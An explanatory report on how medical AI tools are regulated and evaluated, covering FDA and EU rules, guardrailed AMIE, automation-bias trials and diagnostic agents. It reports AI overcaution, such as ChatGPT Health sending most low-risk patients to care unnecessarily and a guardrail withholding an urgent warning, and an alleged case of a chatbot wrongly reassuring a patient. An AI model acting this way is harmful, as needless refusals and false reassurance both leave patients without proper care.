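FDA's January 2026 guidance relaxed the first of these positions. FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This seems sensible where a guideline recommends only one treatment, because the old position encouraged developers to add options that no doctor would choose. The risk is that the developer decides when only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees a single answer has less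 reason to question it. FDA remains concerned about time-critical decisions, in which a doctor may have no time to review the recommendation.

The guidance did not extend the exemption to software for patients. FDA could not have done so, because Congress limited the exemption in the statute to software for a "health care professional."

### Three products under the four conditions

| Condition | Chatbot for patients | Guideline assistant for doctors | Image reader |
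|---|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met for typed questions, but not if it interprets an X-ray or heart tracing | Met if it uses only text | Not met |
| Medical information | Usually met | Met | Cannot rescue it |
| Advice to a professional | Not met | Met | Cannot rescue it |
| Basis open to review | Not met, as no professional is involved | Met if it shows its sources and reasoning | Cannot rescue it |
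| Result | No exemption, so intended use decides | Exempt if it meets all four | A device if its purpose is medical |

Losing the exemption does not automatically make a patient chatbot a device, since its maker must also intend a medical purpose. Even then, FDA may not act. Under its policy on mobile medical apps, FDA has long stated that it does not intend to enforce the rules for symptom checkers, which take a checklist of symptoms and suggest possible conditions and when to see a doctor. A chatbot that interprets someone's full medical record does much more, and it is not clear that the policy covers it.

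OpenAI's product for clinicians, ChatGPT for Healthcare, fits the second column. The November 13 version of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) forbids using it to analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, and requires clinicians to use independent judgement without "relying primarily or solely on the output". These two terms match the first and fourth conditions so closely that OpenAI probably wrote them with the statute in mind. But the same document excludes diagnosis and treatment for all of OpenAI's services, which is odd for a product meant for "decision-making about a patient". Three days later, OpenAI announced agents that operate other healthcare software, in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. An agent that carries out a task is harder to fit under an exemption for recommendations that a professional reviews first.

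The hip-fracture detector and the retinopathy system both fail the first condition because they analyse images, even if they explain each result clearly. A developer who wants to sell such a system for diagnosis must meet FDA's rules for devices, and so must commit to a stated use.

### When users go beyond an authorised use

The way a device is used can drift from its authorised use, even when that use is precisely defined. In some strokes, a clot blocks one of the large arteries in the brain, and doctors have to reopen it quickly to save brain tissue. Stroke-triage software analyses a CT scan of the blood vessels and alerts a specialist if it finds a suspected blockage. A radiologist still has to read every scan, so the software is meant only to move some patients up the queue.

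In April 2022 FDA wrote to health care providers about this software. The agency had information suggesting that some of them were relying on the software to rule out blockages. It reminded them that a patient may have a blockage even when the software raises no alert, and that some products do not examine every vessel where a blockage can occur.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a blockage and the software flags 90 of them. If the software is used as authorised, a radiologist finds the other 10 at the normal time, so the software does them no harm. If a doctor treats the missing alert as a negative result, those 10 may not get treatment in time. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but the FDA authorised it on evidence about prioritising scans, and 90% sensitivity is much too low to rule out this kind of stroke.

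A letter is a weak remedy for this because a clinician who relies on the absence of an alert at 3 a.m. may never have seen the letter. Making the limit clear on the screen would probably help more, for example by never displaying "no blockage found".

### The position in Europe

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the manufacturer's intended purpose for a device, which it defines by the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional material and statements, and clinical evaluation. A company that advertises diagnosis therefore cannot safely rely on a disclaimer in its terms.

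The regulation has no equivalent of the US exemption for decision support. Medical software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent certifier, called a notified body, has to assess it. A guideline assistant that is exempt in the United States may therefore need certification in Europe if it gives advice on individual patients.

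OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of ChatGPT Health's first release, and the feature is still limited to the United States, according to OpenAI's help page. People can ask ChatGPT health questions without the feature, so keeping it out of Europe does more to protect European users' records than to shield them from bad advice.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including medical devices with AI that need a notified body's assessment. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. For stroke-triage software, developers would have to make sure users know that a scan without an alert may still show a blockage.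 Article 14 does not require a doctor to approve every result.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Medical devices belong to the second group, so their date is August 2028. But Annex III also lists emergency patient triage systems, so the maker of a triage system that is also a medical device would be wise to prepare for December 2027. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, regardless of these dates. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act under which most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

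### Tight limits and the harm of too much caution

Supporters of tight limits can point to the lawsuit that Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, filed against OpenAI on July 22, 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) reports his allegations that ChatGPT called his dizziness and blood pressure swings "not something dangerous", and that he delayed care for about six weeks before a clot in his lungs nearly killed him. He wants the court to halt the health feature until independent auditors verify that it is safe. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that blaming a chatbot alone for someone's medical decisions oversimplifies them. The court has not established the facts, and the events predate ChatGPT Health. But the alleged advice would be a diagnostic judgement in the ordinary sense, and a disclaimer did not prevent it.

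A narrow system is also easier to test. Every result in the retinopathy trial could be compared with one reference grade, but nobody can list everything people will ask a chatbot or set a reference standard for all of it.

The argument against tight limits is that people ask chatbots about their health because they have no one else to ask. Girish Nadkarni, the triage study's senior author, told Healthcare Brew that people need such tools because access to care is limited. A chatbot that refuses to discuss symptoms, or sends everybody to a doctor, doesn't help these people. Users who get the same warning every time may also learn to ignore it.

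A rough calculation with OpenAI's own figures shows that both harms matter at this scale. If 300 million people ask health questions in a week and 1% of them have an emergency, a model that is right 99% of the time would miss 30,000 emergencies and needlessly send almost 3 million people to an emergency department. The 1% emergency rate is invented, but emergencies are surely a small share of health questions, so needless referrals would far outnumber missed emergencies even at equal accuracy, though each missed emergency is much worse.

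Excessive caution can depart from clinical criteria. The guidelines behind the triage test support staying at home with an ordinary sore throat, so a system that sends the patient to a doctor has not followed them. Much of this caution seems to come from missing information. Among patients who could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health's advice was too urgent in 95% of answers without objective findings and in 34% with them. A system that first asked for a temperature or a pulse could probably reassure more people safely.

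More information did not fix the dangerous errors. ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 81% of answers with measurements and 94% without, and it under-triaged ketoacidosis only when it had the laboratory results. For a short list of conditions like ketoacidosis, a fixed rule that overrides the model would be safer. If the records show type 1 diabetes and blood results that meet the criteria for ketoacidosis, the rule would advise going to the emergency department now. It would have corrected all five under-triaged ketoacidosis answers, and it would send few people to the emergency department needlessly because few people have such results.

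## Guardrailed AMIE: a diagnosis withheld until a doctor approves it

Google has tested a version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), its LLM-based research chatbot for medical conversations, that interviews the patient and drafts a diagnosis. The patient sees the draft only after a doctor has approved it. This is stricter than a disclaimer like the one for ChatGPT Health, which doesn't stop a chatbot from telling a user what might be wrong. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) call the system guardrailed AMIE in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*.

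The doctor reviews the case after the conversation and remains responsible for the decision. Some earlier chatbots needed doctors to be available during the conversation. With Mo, from the telehealth company Alan, a general practitioner has to rate every reply within 15 minutes, so the number of patients it can serve at any time depends on how many doctors are on duty.

### How the system withholds advice

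Guardrailed AMIE is not allowed to give the patient a diagnosis, or to recommend treatments, tests, referrals or lifestyle changes specific to that patient. It divides its work among three components, all built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model.

1. The dialogue component takes a general history, then forms a hidden list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to tell them apart. At the end it summarises what it has heard and asks the patient to correct it.
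2. The guardrail checks each reply before it reaches the patient. If it finds individual advice, it rewrites the reply, with at most three attempts per turn.
3. The note component writes a SOAP note, a standard medical record with four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and findings), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan. It writes the facts first, reasons from them to the diagnoses and plan, and finally drafts a message to the patient in plain language.

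To test the guardrail, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 older AMIE conversations. They agreed with each other 80% of the time. The researchers averaged the ratings of the two students who agreed most, and the guardrail's model matched that average on 96% of turns. This test slightly favours the model, because choosing the two most similar raters removes some of the hard cases.

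At 96% accuracy per turn, about 41% of conversations would contain at least one misjudged turn (1 − 0.96¹³), assuming independent errors and 13 turns, the average length of the older conversations. Many of those misjudgments would be false alarms, which lead only to an unnecessary rewrite. The dialogue component is also instructed not to give advice, so the guardrail is a second layer of protection.

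### One consultation from start to finish

Vedadi and colleagues reproduce a complete consultation with an actor playing Amy Zhang, aged 47. Amy writes that she has a burning feeling in her stomach, worse after meals, and that she vomited twice last week. The system asks about the timing of the pain, her weight, past illnesses, medicines and family history. She replies that she has lost two or three kilograms. She sometimes takes omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, and she takes ibuprofen for headaches.

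The system summarises all this and asks whether it has missed anything. Amy replies that it hadn't asked, but her vomit looked as if it had coffee grounds in it. This is a strong sign of bleeding in or near the stomach, and she mentions it only because the system invited corrections. In the same scenario, the comparison clinician, a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, asked directly about blood and also learned of black, tarry stools.

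Amy asks whether it could be cancer. The system answers that it can't give a diagnosis, that a doctor will review the conversation and that she will receive instructions by email.

The draft note gives a peptic ulcer (an open sore in the lining of the stomach or upper gut) as the most likely diagnosis, which is the answer the scenario's writers intended. It also lists stomach cancer as a possibility. The plan is an urgent endoscopy (an examination with a camera on a flexible tube), an acid-reducing drug twice a day and a referral to a specialist.

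The overseeing doctor sees the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side on a screen the researchers call the clinician cockpit. The doctor can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. In Amy's case, the doctor sent the message after adding a warning that she should go straight to hospital if the vomiting returned, especially with blood, severe pain or fever.

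Amy might be bleeding internally and badly needed the warning, but she would get it only by email, when the doctor reached her case. Telling her during the chat to go to hospital would probably have counted as individual advice, which the guardrail is designed to remove. A fixed exception for a short list of emergency signs would avoid this delay. Overseeing doctors interviewed after the study also wanted more than two options, including a way to call an ambulance.

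The review also missed a problem with ibuprofen, which can cause ulcers and make them bleed. Neither the draft's advice nor the doctor's addition told Amy to stop taking it, but the comparison clinician's plan did say to avoid that class of painkiller.

### The study with patient actors

The study used 60 scenarios like Amy's. The researchers chose the conditions, and a laboratory that prepares simulated clinical exams wrote the scenarios. Only half involved conditions that British guidance expects physician assistants to handle independently. An actor played each scenario three times: with guardrailed AMIE, with one of 20 early-career primary care doctors, and with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients, often under a doctor's oversight. Everyone communicated by text. Like AMIE, the human clinicians had to write a note for review and could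 not give individual advice.

Another 20 primary care doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the notes without being told who had written them. A separate group of 19 rated the conversations, the notes and the reviewers' decisions.

| Result | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
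| Listed warning signs covered | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| First diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Expected next steps included in the plan | 39% | 34% | 33% |
| Message sent, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |

The guardrail worked well. In six of the 60 conversations the rater was not confident that the system had avoided giving individual advice, but in none was the rater sure that it had given any. Raters were sure that the primary care doctors had given advice in 15% of theirs. But only one rater judged each conversation, and even with no definite breaches in 60 conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. Actors also played the patients, and a frightened real patient may press harder for advice.

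Raters preferred the system's notes for accuracy, completeness and readability, except in the objective section. The system often left that section empty even when the actor could have reported a temperature or a pulse.

The diagnosis scores call for some caution because they were assigned by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model the system runs on. It may have scored answers phrased like its own too highly. Human raters also ranked the system's diagnoses first, so the order is probably right, though the size of the gaps may be off.

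The plans were much weaker than the diagnoses. All three groups left out most of the steps the scenario writers expected, and often failed to send patients for more urgent care when they needed it. The 39% figure shows that a correct diagnosis can come with an incomplete plan, but it doesn't measure agreement with clinical guidelines, because the expected steps came from the writers' own answer keys.

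Reviewing one of the system's cases took slightly longer than reviewing a clinician's, probably because the system's notes were longer. But reviewing the system's case took about 40% less time than a primary care doctor spent on a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. A clinic can't assume it would save that much time on an ordinary visit, because the two times come from separate studies and doctors don't usually consult by text.

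The comparison with human clinicians deserves even less weight. Medical schools teach doctors to link their questions to a diagnosis, but in this study they had to suppress that habit, in a text chat, with no training in the format. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of how well these professions work. The study is decent evidence that an LLM can take a history under such rules, but not that it would outperform a nurse practitioner in a clinic. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the work and employed all of its authors.

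### Whether the doctors' review improved the result

The case for this design depends on the doctor catching the system's mistakes, but the simulated study showed little sign of this in the diagnoses. The reviewers' edits improved the system's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. When the same reviewers edited the primary care doctors' notes, they improved the diagnoses in 12 cases.

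Chance would produce some of this difference, because notes that start with high ratings have more room to fall. But the raters also judged that reviewers had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43% of cases, and they saw no statistically significant improvement across the quality measures after editing.

The review may still have been useful. Reviewers consistently corrected invented or misremembered details, and their edits improved the advice on follow-up. A rating of overall quality is also a poor measure of rare, serious errors. Four good corrections could outweigh 13 slightly worse lists if one of the corrections prevented a death, but the study was too small and too artificial to determine whether they did.

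The reviewers had no training for the task and didn't know what kind of clinic they were supposed to be working in. A reviewer might add a test that a rater with a different clinic in mind considers unnecessary. Vedadi and colleagues therefore expect better results from trained reviewers. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it for this system.

### AMIE with real patients in Boston

In a later study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults at a large primary care practice in Boston chatted with another version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Unlike guardrailed AMIE, this version told patients at the end of the chat about possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. The doctor then received the transcript and a summary.

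The safeguard was a doctor who watched each conversation live over a video call and could stop it. None of the 100 conversations met the criteria for stopping, which is reassuring, but the true rate could still be about 3%. The supervising doctors spoke up three times, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE for placing a past operation in the future.

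Three specialists in internal medicine read each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list included that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointment (90%), and ranked it first for 55 (56%). Guardrailed AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 82% of the simulated cases. The two figures can't be compared precisely, because the systems used different models and the studies scored them differently. The simulated cases also had a single correct diagnosis written in advance, which real patients don't have.

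Even the 90% may be too high. In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, and many of those clinicians had read AMIE's list before they saw the patient. If the list influenced their diagnoses, AMIE was scored partly against its own output, a problem similar to the label leakage in the sepsis records. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower in the 46 cases confirmed by a test, but the difference was not significant.

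Doctors who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans against those of the patients' own clinicians. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had advantages over AMIE, including the patient's records, a physical examination and AMIE's own transcript. But the researchers usually shortened AMIE's list of diagnoses to the length of the clinician's, which hid AMIE's tendency to suggest too many.

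The most useful finding for human review is that clinicians did not always have a chance to read the transcript or summary before a visit. They reported this in 16 of 60 surveys (27%). Staff had to store each transcript securely and email it, and some did not arrive in time. Guardrailed AMIE would at least hold its message until a doctor acted, though a doctor in a hurry can approve a message without reading it properly.

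The study excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints, needed emergency care or lacked a laptop or desktop computer. It therefore provides little evidence about the people for whom a missed warning sign would be most dangerous.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial, planted errors to see whether doctors would find them, which neither AMIE study did. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences led the trial between June and August 2025.

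The trial recruited 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could choose whether to consult suggestions from GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that ChatGPT then used. One group got suggestions without errors. The researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes into the other group's suggestions. The physicians did not know which group they were in.

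About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI. According to NEJM Clinician, a summary service from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, physicians given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on the main outcome, a combined measure of diagnostic reasoning.

The trial also scored the physicians' first-choice diagnoses. According to MedPath, it gave 18 points for the best diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative and 0 for a wrong one, then converted the total to a percentage of the maximum. A physician who would have diagnosed all six cases correctly but accepted one wrong suggestion would score 83% instead of 100%.

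Both groups had access to the same kind of help, so the errors most likely caused the difference. The average probably understates the effect on those who consulted the AI. If the 30% who never consulted it were unaffected, the loss among the others was about 1.4 times the average (1 ÷ 0.7).

The trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice, because it had no group working without AI. Correct suggestions probably raised the first group's scores, so part of the gap may be a benefit the second group missed rather than harm from the errors. The doctors also worked on written cases with no patient at risk, and the researchers chose how many errors to insert, so the results don't measure how often doctors are misled in practice.

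The trial still gives reason to doubt that training alone, or the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for, is enough. These physicians had taken a 20-hour course and were free to ignore the AI, yet the errors got through. The trial's registration on Veeva lists possible causes, including tiredness, time pressure and a feeling that somebody else shares the responsibility. That last cause could easily arise with guardrailed AMIE, where a doctor approves a note that software has already written and checked.

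The same group then designed a trial of a possible remedy, described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to see an LLM's suggestions with or without a prompt to be careful. According to the registration on Syfrah, the prompt combined a figure for the model's general accuracy with a colour that showed how confident to be in each case.

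Such a colour can help only if it reflects how likely the diagnosis is to be correct. In the Boston study, AMIE's confidence rose as each conversation went on, but higher confidence did not go with better accuracy. A green light based on that confidence would sometimes mark a wrong diagnosis as safe, and could make automation bias worse.

### A trial in which doctor and AI each gave an opinion

In *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a more structured way for doctors to work with an LLM. They randomised 70 clinicians to three groups. In two of them, the clinician and a customised version of GPT-4 each assessed the case, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. The AI gave its opinion first in one of these groups and second in the other. The third group used traditional resources without the AI.

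Everett and colleagues report that clinicians reached 85% accuracy when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for those using traditional resources.

These results do not contradict the Lahore trial. Whether AI advice helps on average depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose good advice raises a doctor's accuracy by *g* points, bad advice lowers it by *l* points, and a share *p* of the advice is bad. The advice helps overall if

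(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p* × *l*, which is the same as *p* < *g* / (*g* + *l*)

Suppose a good suggestion gains the doctor 10 points and a bad one loses 30. The suggestions then help overall as long as fewer than a quarter of them are wrong. Everett and colleagues used the AI's own opinions, which were evidently right often enough to help. In Lahore the researchers deliberately raised *p*, the share of suggestions that were wrong. A good review design reduces *l*, the damage from a bad suggestion, while keeping most of *g*, the gain from a good one.

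The Everett trial had no group that used the same AI without the structure, so it cannot show whether the structure caused the better results. The clinicians may have improved simply because they saw a good second opinion.

### Which kinds of review have evidence behind them

Guardrailed AMIE could show doctors the transcript and ask for their diagnosis before revealing its draft. A doctor who has already written "gallstones" is more likely to notice when the draft says something else, but this step would take more of the doctor's time, and the evidence for it is thin. In the Everett trial, the group that saw the AI's opinion first did at least as well as the group that committed to a diagnosis beforehand. The three-point difference is too small to show that either order is better. The trial also did not test what happens when the AI is confidently wrong, which is when the order should matter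 most.

The case for showing the doctor the original facts is stronger. All ten doctors who helped to design guardrailed AMIE's review screen wanted to see the conversation itself. In one instance in the study, the system left out a patient's pain in the upper right of the abdomen, and then argued that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A doctor who read only that argument would have found it sensible, because the pain was the evidence against it, and could have discovered the mistake only by reading the transcript.

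Brodeur and colleagues think that showing doctors the model's own reasoning is unlikely to improve their diagnoses. They didn't show it to the clinicians in Boston, mainly because it was too long to read before a visit. In the simulated study, reviewers often deleted the system's justification for its diagnoses to shorten the note. A short reason with a link to the patient's own words would be easier to check than the full reasoning, though none of these trials compared them.

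*Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) describes an earlier randomised trial in which physicians with access to a chatbot spent longer on their cases and made safer decisions than those without. The extra time may partly explain the safer decisions, although the trial did not vary time separately. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies and found no overall time saving when clinicians worked with an LLM. Clinicians using one took 0.4 minutes longer on average, with a confidence interval from about four minutes less to five minutes more. The paper also reports factual errors in about 26% to 36% of the documentation, which therefore needed careful checking.

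A clinic that adopts a system like guardrailed AMIE should therefore try to save time on the interview without cutting the time doctors have for review. It can also check whether the review works by using the method from Lahore, adding a few test cases with known errors to the queue and counting how many the doctors catch before they approve the message.

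## Abdominal emergencies: whether models order the tests that guidelines require

Vedadi and colleagues scored guardrailed AMIE's plans against the scenario writers' answer keys. Checking a model against real guidelines requires patient records that include test results, and a setup that gives the model each result only after it requests that test.

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) built such a test, called MIMIC-CDM (for clinical decision-making), from the records of 2,400 patients who came to a Boston emergency department with acute abdominal pain. The records come from MIMIC-IV, the database Ramadan and colleagues used to study leaked diagnostic codes. Each patient had one of four diseases: 957 had appendicitis, 648 had cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), 538 had pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas), and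 257 had diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall).

### A work-up replayed from records

The model first reads the patient's history, which describes the symptoms and how they developed. It then writes its reasoning and requests a physical examination, a laboratory test or an imaging study. A program looks for the result in the patient's record and returns it, or reports that it is unavailable. These steps repeat until the model gives a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

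To keep the diagnosis out of the material, the researchers dropped patients whose history already named the disease, most of whom had transferred from elsewhere with a diagnosis, and blanked out any remaining mentions. They kept only the radiologist's findings from each imaging report, because the conclusion often contained the diagnosis. Even the findings sometimes nearly revealed it. Radiologists described the appendix as dilated, enlarged or full of fluid in 83% of the appendicitis reports, which is probably why every model did best on that disease.

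### Turning a guideline into a checklist

Hager and colleagues took one guideline for each disease and looked for steps that a program could check. All four guidelines recommend a physical examination, preferably as the first step, so the program recorded whether the model requested one and whether it did so first.

For laboratory tests, the researchers defined the categories of test that each disease requires, including inflammation, liver and gallbladder function, pancreatic enzymes, and the severity of pancreatitis. A model passes a category by requesting at least one test from it, such as lipase for pancreatic enzymes. A dictionary of synonyms, abbreviations and panel names lets the program recognise "complete blood count" as several tests.

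The researchers did not penalise a model for skipping imaging, because the guidelines discuss the strengths of each type of scan for different patients, and practice varies.

A checklist like this has no penalty for unnecessary tests, so a model that orders every test gets a perfect score. It also counts every omission equally, unlike harm ratings of intermediate decisions. Its scope is much narrower than that of benchmarks built from thousands of individual recommendations.

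The doctors who had treated these patients ordered tests from every required category. The comparison somewhat overstates their performance, because a patient whose doctor never ordered pancreatic enzymes may have gone home with another diagnosis and would then be missing from the dataset.

### What the 2024 models did

The data agreement barred the researchers from sending records to outside companies, so they tested five open models derived from Meta's Llama 2. Two medical models, Clinical Camel and Meditron, could not carry out the step-by-step task, which left Llama 2 Chat, OASST and WizardLM. All five could handle only about 2,400 words at a time and are now obsolete, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

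| Measure | Llama 2 Chat | OASST | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested a physical examination | 98% | 88% | 64% |
| Requested it first | 97% | 80% | 53% |
| Recognised a high laboratory result as high | 50% | 77% | 24% |
| Recognised a low result as low | 27% | 70% | 46% |
| Correct diagnosis when gathering information | 45.5% | 54.9% | 53.9% |
| Correct diagnosis when given all the information | 58.8% | 67.8% | 65.1% |

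OASST was the best of the three models at ordering laboratory tests, but it requested pancreatic enzymes in only 56.5% of pancreatitis cases. It diagnosed 44.1% of those cases correctly.

Missing tests were only part of the problem. When these three models received all the relevant results at the start, their accuracy rose by 11 to 13 points. On 80 cases presented this way, all five models, including the medical ones, were on average 16 to 25 points less accurate than four hospital doctors. The three models in the table also often misread the information they had. For the two rows on laboratory results, the researchers gave each model a value with its normal range and asked only whether the value was below, within or above that range.

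The models also tended to do better with less information. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy in pancreatitis rose by 21.6 points when it was given only the history and laboratory results, without the examination and scans. Following the guideline more fully could therefore have made their diagnoses worse. A developer who tuned these models for accuracy alone might have trained them to skip recommended tests.

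### Agents that write text and one that does not

Newer systems do far better on the same kind of case. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an LLM agent that works in a virtual copy of a hospital's record system. It questions a simulated patient, whose answers follow the recorded history, and has 11 tools for ordering tests, prescribing drugs and scheduling procedures. On more than 500 cases from MIMIC-IV, MIRA performed at least as well as two groups of physicians. A later version, MIRA-v2, runs on a hospital's own servers.

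Agents like MIRA leave a transcript, but a written explanation may omit the finding that drove a decision. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) presents Decision2Care, an agent that writes no text. It works through lists of options, and its model returns a probability for every option on each list.

It uses two kinds of question. In the first, the model chooses among named options, such as an examination, laboratory tests, imaging or a final diagnosis. The options' probabilities add up to 1, and a simple program carries out the most probable one. The second is a yes/no question, such as whether to order a particular blood test now, and the program orders the test if the probability of "yes" is at least 0.5.

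If the model gives lipase a probability of 0.62 and troponin, a marker of heart damage, 0.08, the program orders lipase and logs both numbers, along with the information the model had at that point. A reviewer can then see that troponin was an option and got a low probability. If an LLM agent's transcript doesn't mention troponin, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent considered it. A case involves 233 such questions on average and typically takes about two seconds.

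### A blood clot mistaken for a gallbladder problem

One patient came to hospital with pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after having their gallbladder removed. The cause was a blood clot in the lungs (pulmonary embolism), which doctors often miss.

| Information available | Probability of pulmonary embolism |
|---|---|
| History only | 0.05 |
| After the abdominal CT scan | 0.45 |
| After the chest CT scan | 0.96 |

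The model gave cholecystitis a probability of 0.89 based on the history alone, although the patient's gallbladder had been removed. The history mentioned cholecystitis as the reason for the operation, and the model apparently treated the old diagnosis as current. The later results corrected the error, and the agent diagnosed the embolism in all five runs.

A reviewer can see the initial error and the result that changed the assessment. But Bao and colleagues picked this case partly because the change was so large. They also obtained these probabilities in separate queries that did not affect the work-up, so the numbers do not prove that a growing suspicion of embolism led the agent to order the chest scan.

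### Accuracy on 546 admissions

Bao and colleagues compared Decision2Care with MIRA-v2 on 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases. Decision2Care was right in 86.5% of runs. MIRA-v2 was right in 86.1% with the model GPT-OSS-120B, 89.9% with GLM-5 and 91.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. The LLM agents using GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were more accurate than Decision2Care by a statistically significant margin, but they took more than 40 times as long and cost more than 50 times as much per case.

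More than half of that gap in accuracy came from cholecystitis. When Decision2Care missed it, the model usually diagnosed gallstones without gallbladder inflammation, as one of the medical versions of Llama 2 had done in 2024.

Decision2Care had an advantage in the comparison because it received the recorded history directly. In 164 cases, that history described part of the patient's time in the emergency department, while MIRA-v2 had to question a simulated patient instructed to limit such details. The advantage was probably small, because Decision2Care's accuracy on the seven diseases in the original MIRA-v2 set stayed at 84.6%, weighted for the mix of diseases, when the researchers left those histories out. Some of the researchers had also helped build MIRA and MIRA-v2, so a deliberately weak comparison is unlikely.

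### Which guideline tests Decision2Care obtained

For each disease, Bao and colleagues listed the tests on which a guideline bases the diagnosis, and a model met the requirement if it ordered any one of them. The table shows eight of the 12 diseases, with percentages calculated over five runs per patient.

| Disease | Patients | Tests that count | Obtained | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
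| Appendicitis | 148 | Abdominal ultrasound, CT or MRI | 98% | 99.9% |
| Cholecystitis | 129 | Abdominal ultrasound, MRI or a gallbladder tracer scan | 85% | 78% |
| Pancreatitis | 52 | Lipase, amylase, or abdominal ultrasound or CT | 71% | 92% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 15 | Chest CT, leg vein ultrasound or D-dimer | 87% | 92% |
| Heart failure | 13 | Chest X-ray, natriuretic peptide, ECG or heart ultrasound | 49% | 65% |
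| Heart attack | 13 | Troponin or ECG | 52% | 69% |
| Meningitis | 9 | Spinal fluid analysis | 78% | 100% |
| Bleeding around the brain | 7 | Head CT or spinal fluid analysis | 71% | 43% |

In 11 of the 12 diseases, the most common path led from the physical examination to the test that the guideline requires. The agent obtained that test in 71% to 99% of runs for all of those 11 except heart failure and heart attack.

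The result for heart attack is the most worrying. The agent finished about half of the runs with neither a troponin result nor an ECG, even though all 13 patients had a troponin result on file because the researchers had excluded those without one.

The agent also reached correct diagnoses without the tests. In pancreatitis it was right in 92% of runs but ordered a guideline test in only 71%, so at least a fifth of all runs ended in the right diagnosis without one. In meningitis the share was at least 22%. Some histories may already have mentioned a result, making another test less necessary. But even when the diagnosis of meningitis is correct, a doctor still needs to test the spinal fluid to identify the cause and choose the right drug.

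There has been some progress since 2024. In Decision2Care's first run, 37 of the 52 pancreatitis charts (71%) included enzyme results, while OASST had requested them in 56.5% of its cases. The figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different groups of patients and one counts results while the other counts requests. Models come closer to requesting a physical examination every time. MIRA-v2 requested one in every case with GLM-5 and with Claude Sonnet 5, and Decision2Care did so in 96%. With GPT-OSS-120B the figure was 75%.

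Bao and colleagues give the rates for guideline tests only for Decision2Care, so it is unclear whether the more accurate LLM agents also followed the guidelines more closely. Another weakness of the checklist is that it does not penalise extra tests. Decision2Care requested half of the blood tests that doctors had ordered, more than any version of MIRA-v2. But its blood test orders were less similar to the doctors' than MIRA-v2's were on a measure that does penalise extra tests, so it evidently ordered more tests that the doctors had not.

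### Repeating a diagnosis with one result removed

Because counting orders does not show whether a test affected the diagnosis, Bao and colleagues removed one source of information from each finished chart and had the model diagnose the patient again.

Removing lipase and amylase from the 37 pancreatitis charts that contained them lowered accuracy by 54 points, a net loss of 20 correct diagnoses. Across all diseases, removing CT reports lowered accuracy by 24 points in the patients who had them, and removing ultrasound reports lowered it by 16. This is good evidence that the model used the tests the guidelines emphasise, at least when it had the results.

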